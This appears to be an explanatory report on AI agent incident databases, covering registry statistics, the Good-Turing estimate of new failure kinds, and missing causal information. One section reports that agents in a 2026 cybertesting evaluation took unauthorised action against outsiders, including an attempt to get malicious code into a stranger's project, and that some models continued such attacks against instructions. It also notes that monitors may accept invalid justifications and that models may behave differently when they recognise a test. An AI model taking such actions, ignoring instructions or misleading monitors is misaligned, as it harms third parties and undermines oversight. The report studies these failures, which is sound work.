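Another field shows who acted. The agent took the consequential action in 380 records and was the target in 69. In 36, a person acted on its output, and in two, someone only elicited a response. This distinction helps when comparing mechanisms. If one company's agent deletes a database and another company's employee deletes one on a chatbot's advice, an approval step for agent actions would help only the first company.

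In the registry, 38 per cent of records involve realised harm, but that figure depends mostly on how failures became public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks, attempted attacks and failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosure. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, the overall share would have been much lower without agents being any safer.

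How much more dangerous fully autonomous systems appear also depends on which records are compared and how. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents involved harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about assistants. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the whole registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 45 and 42 per cent.

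InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, and in every test an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. Passing every InjecAgent test would not show whether an agent might delete a database by mistake.

It is hard to say how reliably the registry's labels identify a shared mechanism. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking all 487 records, so the researchers report no measure of agreement between coders. The review can catch slips, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would classify a failure the same way. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

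The registry labels each software-agent record with at least one of ten broad mechanisms from OWASP, a software security organisation. The 451 eligible records have 964 labels, or just over two each on average. If every record had two of the ten labels, chosen at random, two unrelated records would share at least one 38 per cent of the time. A shared label is therefore a reason to compare two failures, but only weak evidence that their causal steps match.

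### Replaying an incident on other models

In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* states that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, which AISI declared a single incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

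Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. In those cases, one evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet after telling the models they had no access. AISI had deliberately provided internet access. Correcting the partner's mistake would have prevented the four earlier incidents but not AISI's, so the first steps in the failures differ. A later step appears to match in at least some of the cases, because Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned that its real targets were part of a simulation.

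In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run with a simulated internet to test whether other models would do the same. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications that the target was a real person outside the test, and had each model continue from there. In separate runs, they asked each model directly whether an attack would harm someone.

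Mythos 5 continued in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. All seven models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5 frequently continued in conditions where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed.

The replay tests only the later steps of the mechanism, because every model inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had made. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios in which the models had to devise any attack themselves. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason they gave in their reasoning when they didn't.

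| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

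GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. When started from Mythos 5's plan, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack, and Opus 5.5 did not. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles, so GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

These results are good evidence that the behaviour can recur in models from at least two developers, but weaker evidence of a common mechanism. One sign of a common mechanism is that all the models tested on this point sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking the target was simulated. One such reason was that the software project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, which are all Anthropic models, often gave these invalid reasons in similar proportions. But only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending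 on the model, included any reasoning about real-world harm, so some attacks may have had a different mechanism.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in a test of alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in 2 per cent of runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often, and they may have held back because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's attacks are also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated. All of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

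The invalid reasoning can also cause a backup to fail. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring software would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's explanation made its actions look acceptable. In the formula for backups, a monitor that accepts the agent's invalid reasoning has a high β.

### Why finer categories make more failures look new

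Whether a failure seems new depends on how narrowly people define kinds of failure, and a researcher can make almost any incident look unprecedented by adding details to its description. An agent deleting data without permission was a familiar kind of failure by 2026, but an agent deleting a bakery's order book during a power cut may never have happened.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing, puts a number on this. If N incidents include n₁ kinds that occur exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about

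n₁ / N.

Suppose that any one of 100 incidents had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other incident was of the same kind. If 40 kinds occur once, that is true of 40 of the 100 incidents, which suggests a 40 per cent chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. With broader categories, the same 100 incidents might include only 5 kinds that occur once, which would lower the estimate to 5 per cent.

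| How someone sorts the same 100 incidents | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident is its own kind | 100 | 100% |
| Narrow categories | 40 | 40% |
| Broad categories | 5 | 5% |
| All are "AI failures" | 0 | 0% |

All four estimates can be right, because they measure different things. A safety engineer should usually prefer categories in which one precaution would work against every member. The 40 per cent estimate overstates how often the engineer will need a new precaution if its narrow categories separate failures that the same approval step would stop. The 5 per cent estimate understates how often if its broad categories combine failures that need different precautions.

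The estimate assumes that each incident, including the next, is an independent draw from the same mix of kinds. AI incidents fit this assumption poorly. New products can fail in ways that older ones couldn't, which makes the estimate too low. Journalists may ignore the tenth chatbot that invents a refund rule, and an editor may list a repeat as a variant, so a database can contain too many kinds that occur once. A faulty update can have the opposite effect by producing a burst of identical failures.

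Missed duplicates lower the estimate. Suppose 10 of the 40 incidents that are the only ones of their kind are each recorded twice. The database now has 110 records and only 30 kinds that appear once, so the estimate falls from 40 to 27 per cent. A category called "other" can also hide new kinds. The Agent Incident Registry sorts the ways failures begin into eight families, and 113 of its 487 records are in the family for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

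### Causes that nobody has published

Matching the causal steps of two failures requires knowing what those steps were, and public records seldom include them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the main fields of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Neither database's main fields included an incident's cause or the version of the application involved.

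*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, partly hoping to learn technical details, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had received one. Some of those responses may explain very little, since an acknowledgement counts as a response.

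Requiring more fields doesn't solve the problem if the sources lack the information to fill them. In the Agent Incident Registry, 390 of the 487 records, or 80 per cent, lack information about whether safeguards worked. What access the agent had to its tools is unknown in all of them. Two agents may both have deleted a database, but if nobody knows whether either needed approval first, nobody can tell whether an approval step would have helped.

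A thorough investigation can reveal much more about why a failure happened. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. The researcher could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, mostly because transport investigators had published detailed reports. Few AI failures outside transport receive such detailed investigation.

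Even without secrecy, the cause of a failure can be hard to identify. Ezell and colleagues point out that OpenAI itself had trouble explaining why its GPT-4o update made the model so flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning but didn't have details of how the models were trained, so they could only offer a hypothesis about why Mythos 5 argued as it did.

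A news article may be enough to establish whether an attacker was involved or whether a person acted on a model's advice, but it is rarely enough to show that two agents went wrong at the same step. Developers are much better placed to show this because they can search their own logs, which outsiders can't. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed that incident, so even a developer can overlook a recurrence.

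Investigators may not need companies to publish everything. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. AISI and Anthropic did something similar after the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation read the complete transcripts, a larger group could see redacted versions, and AISI agreed to share the material with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.
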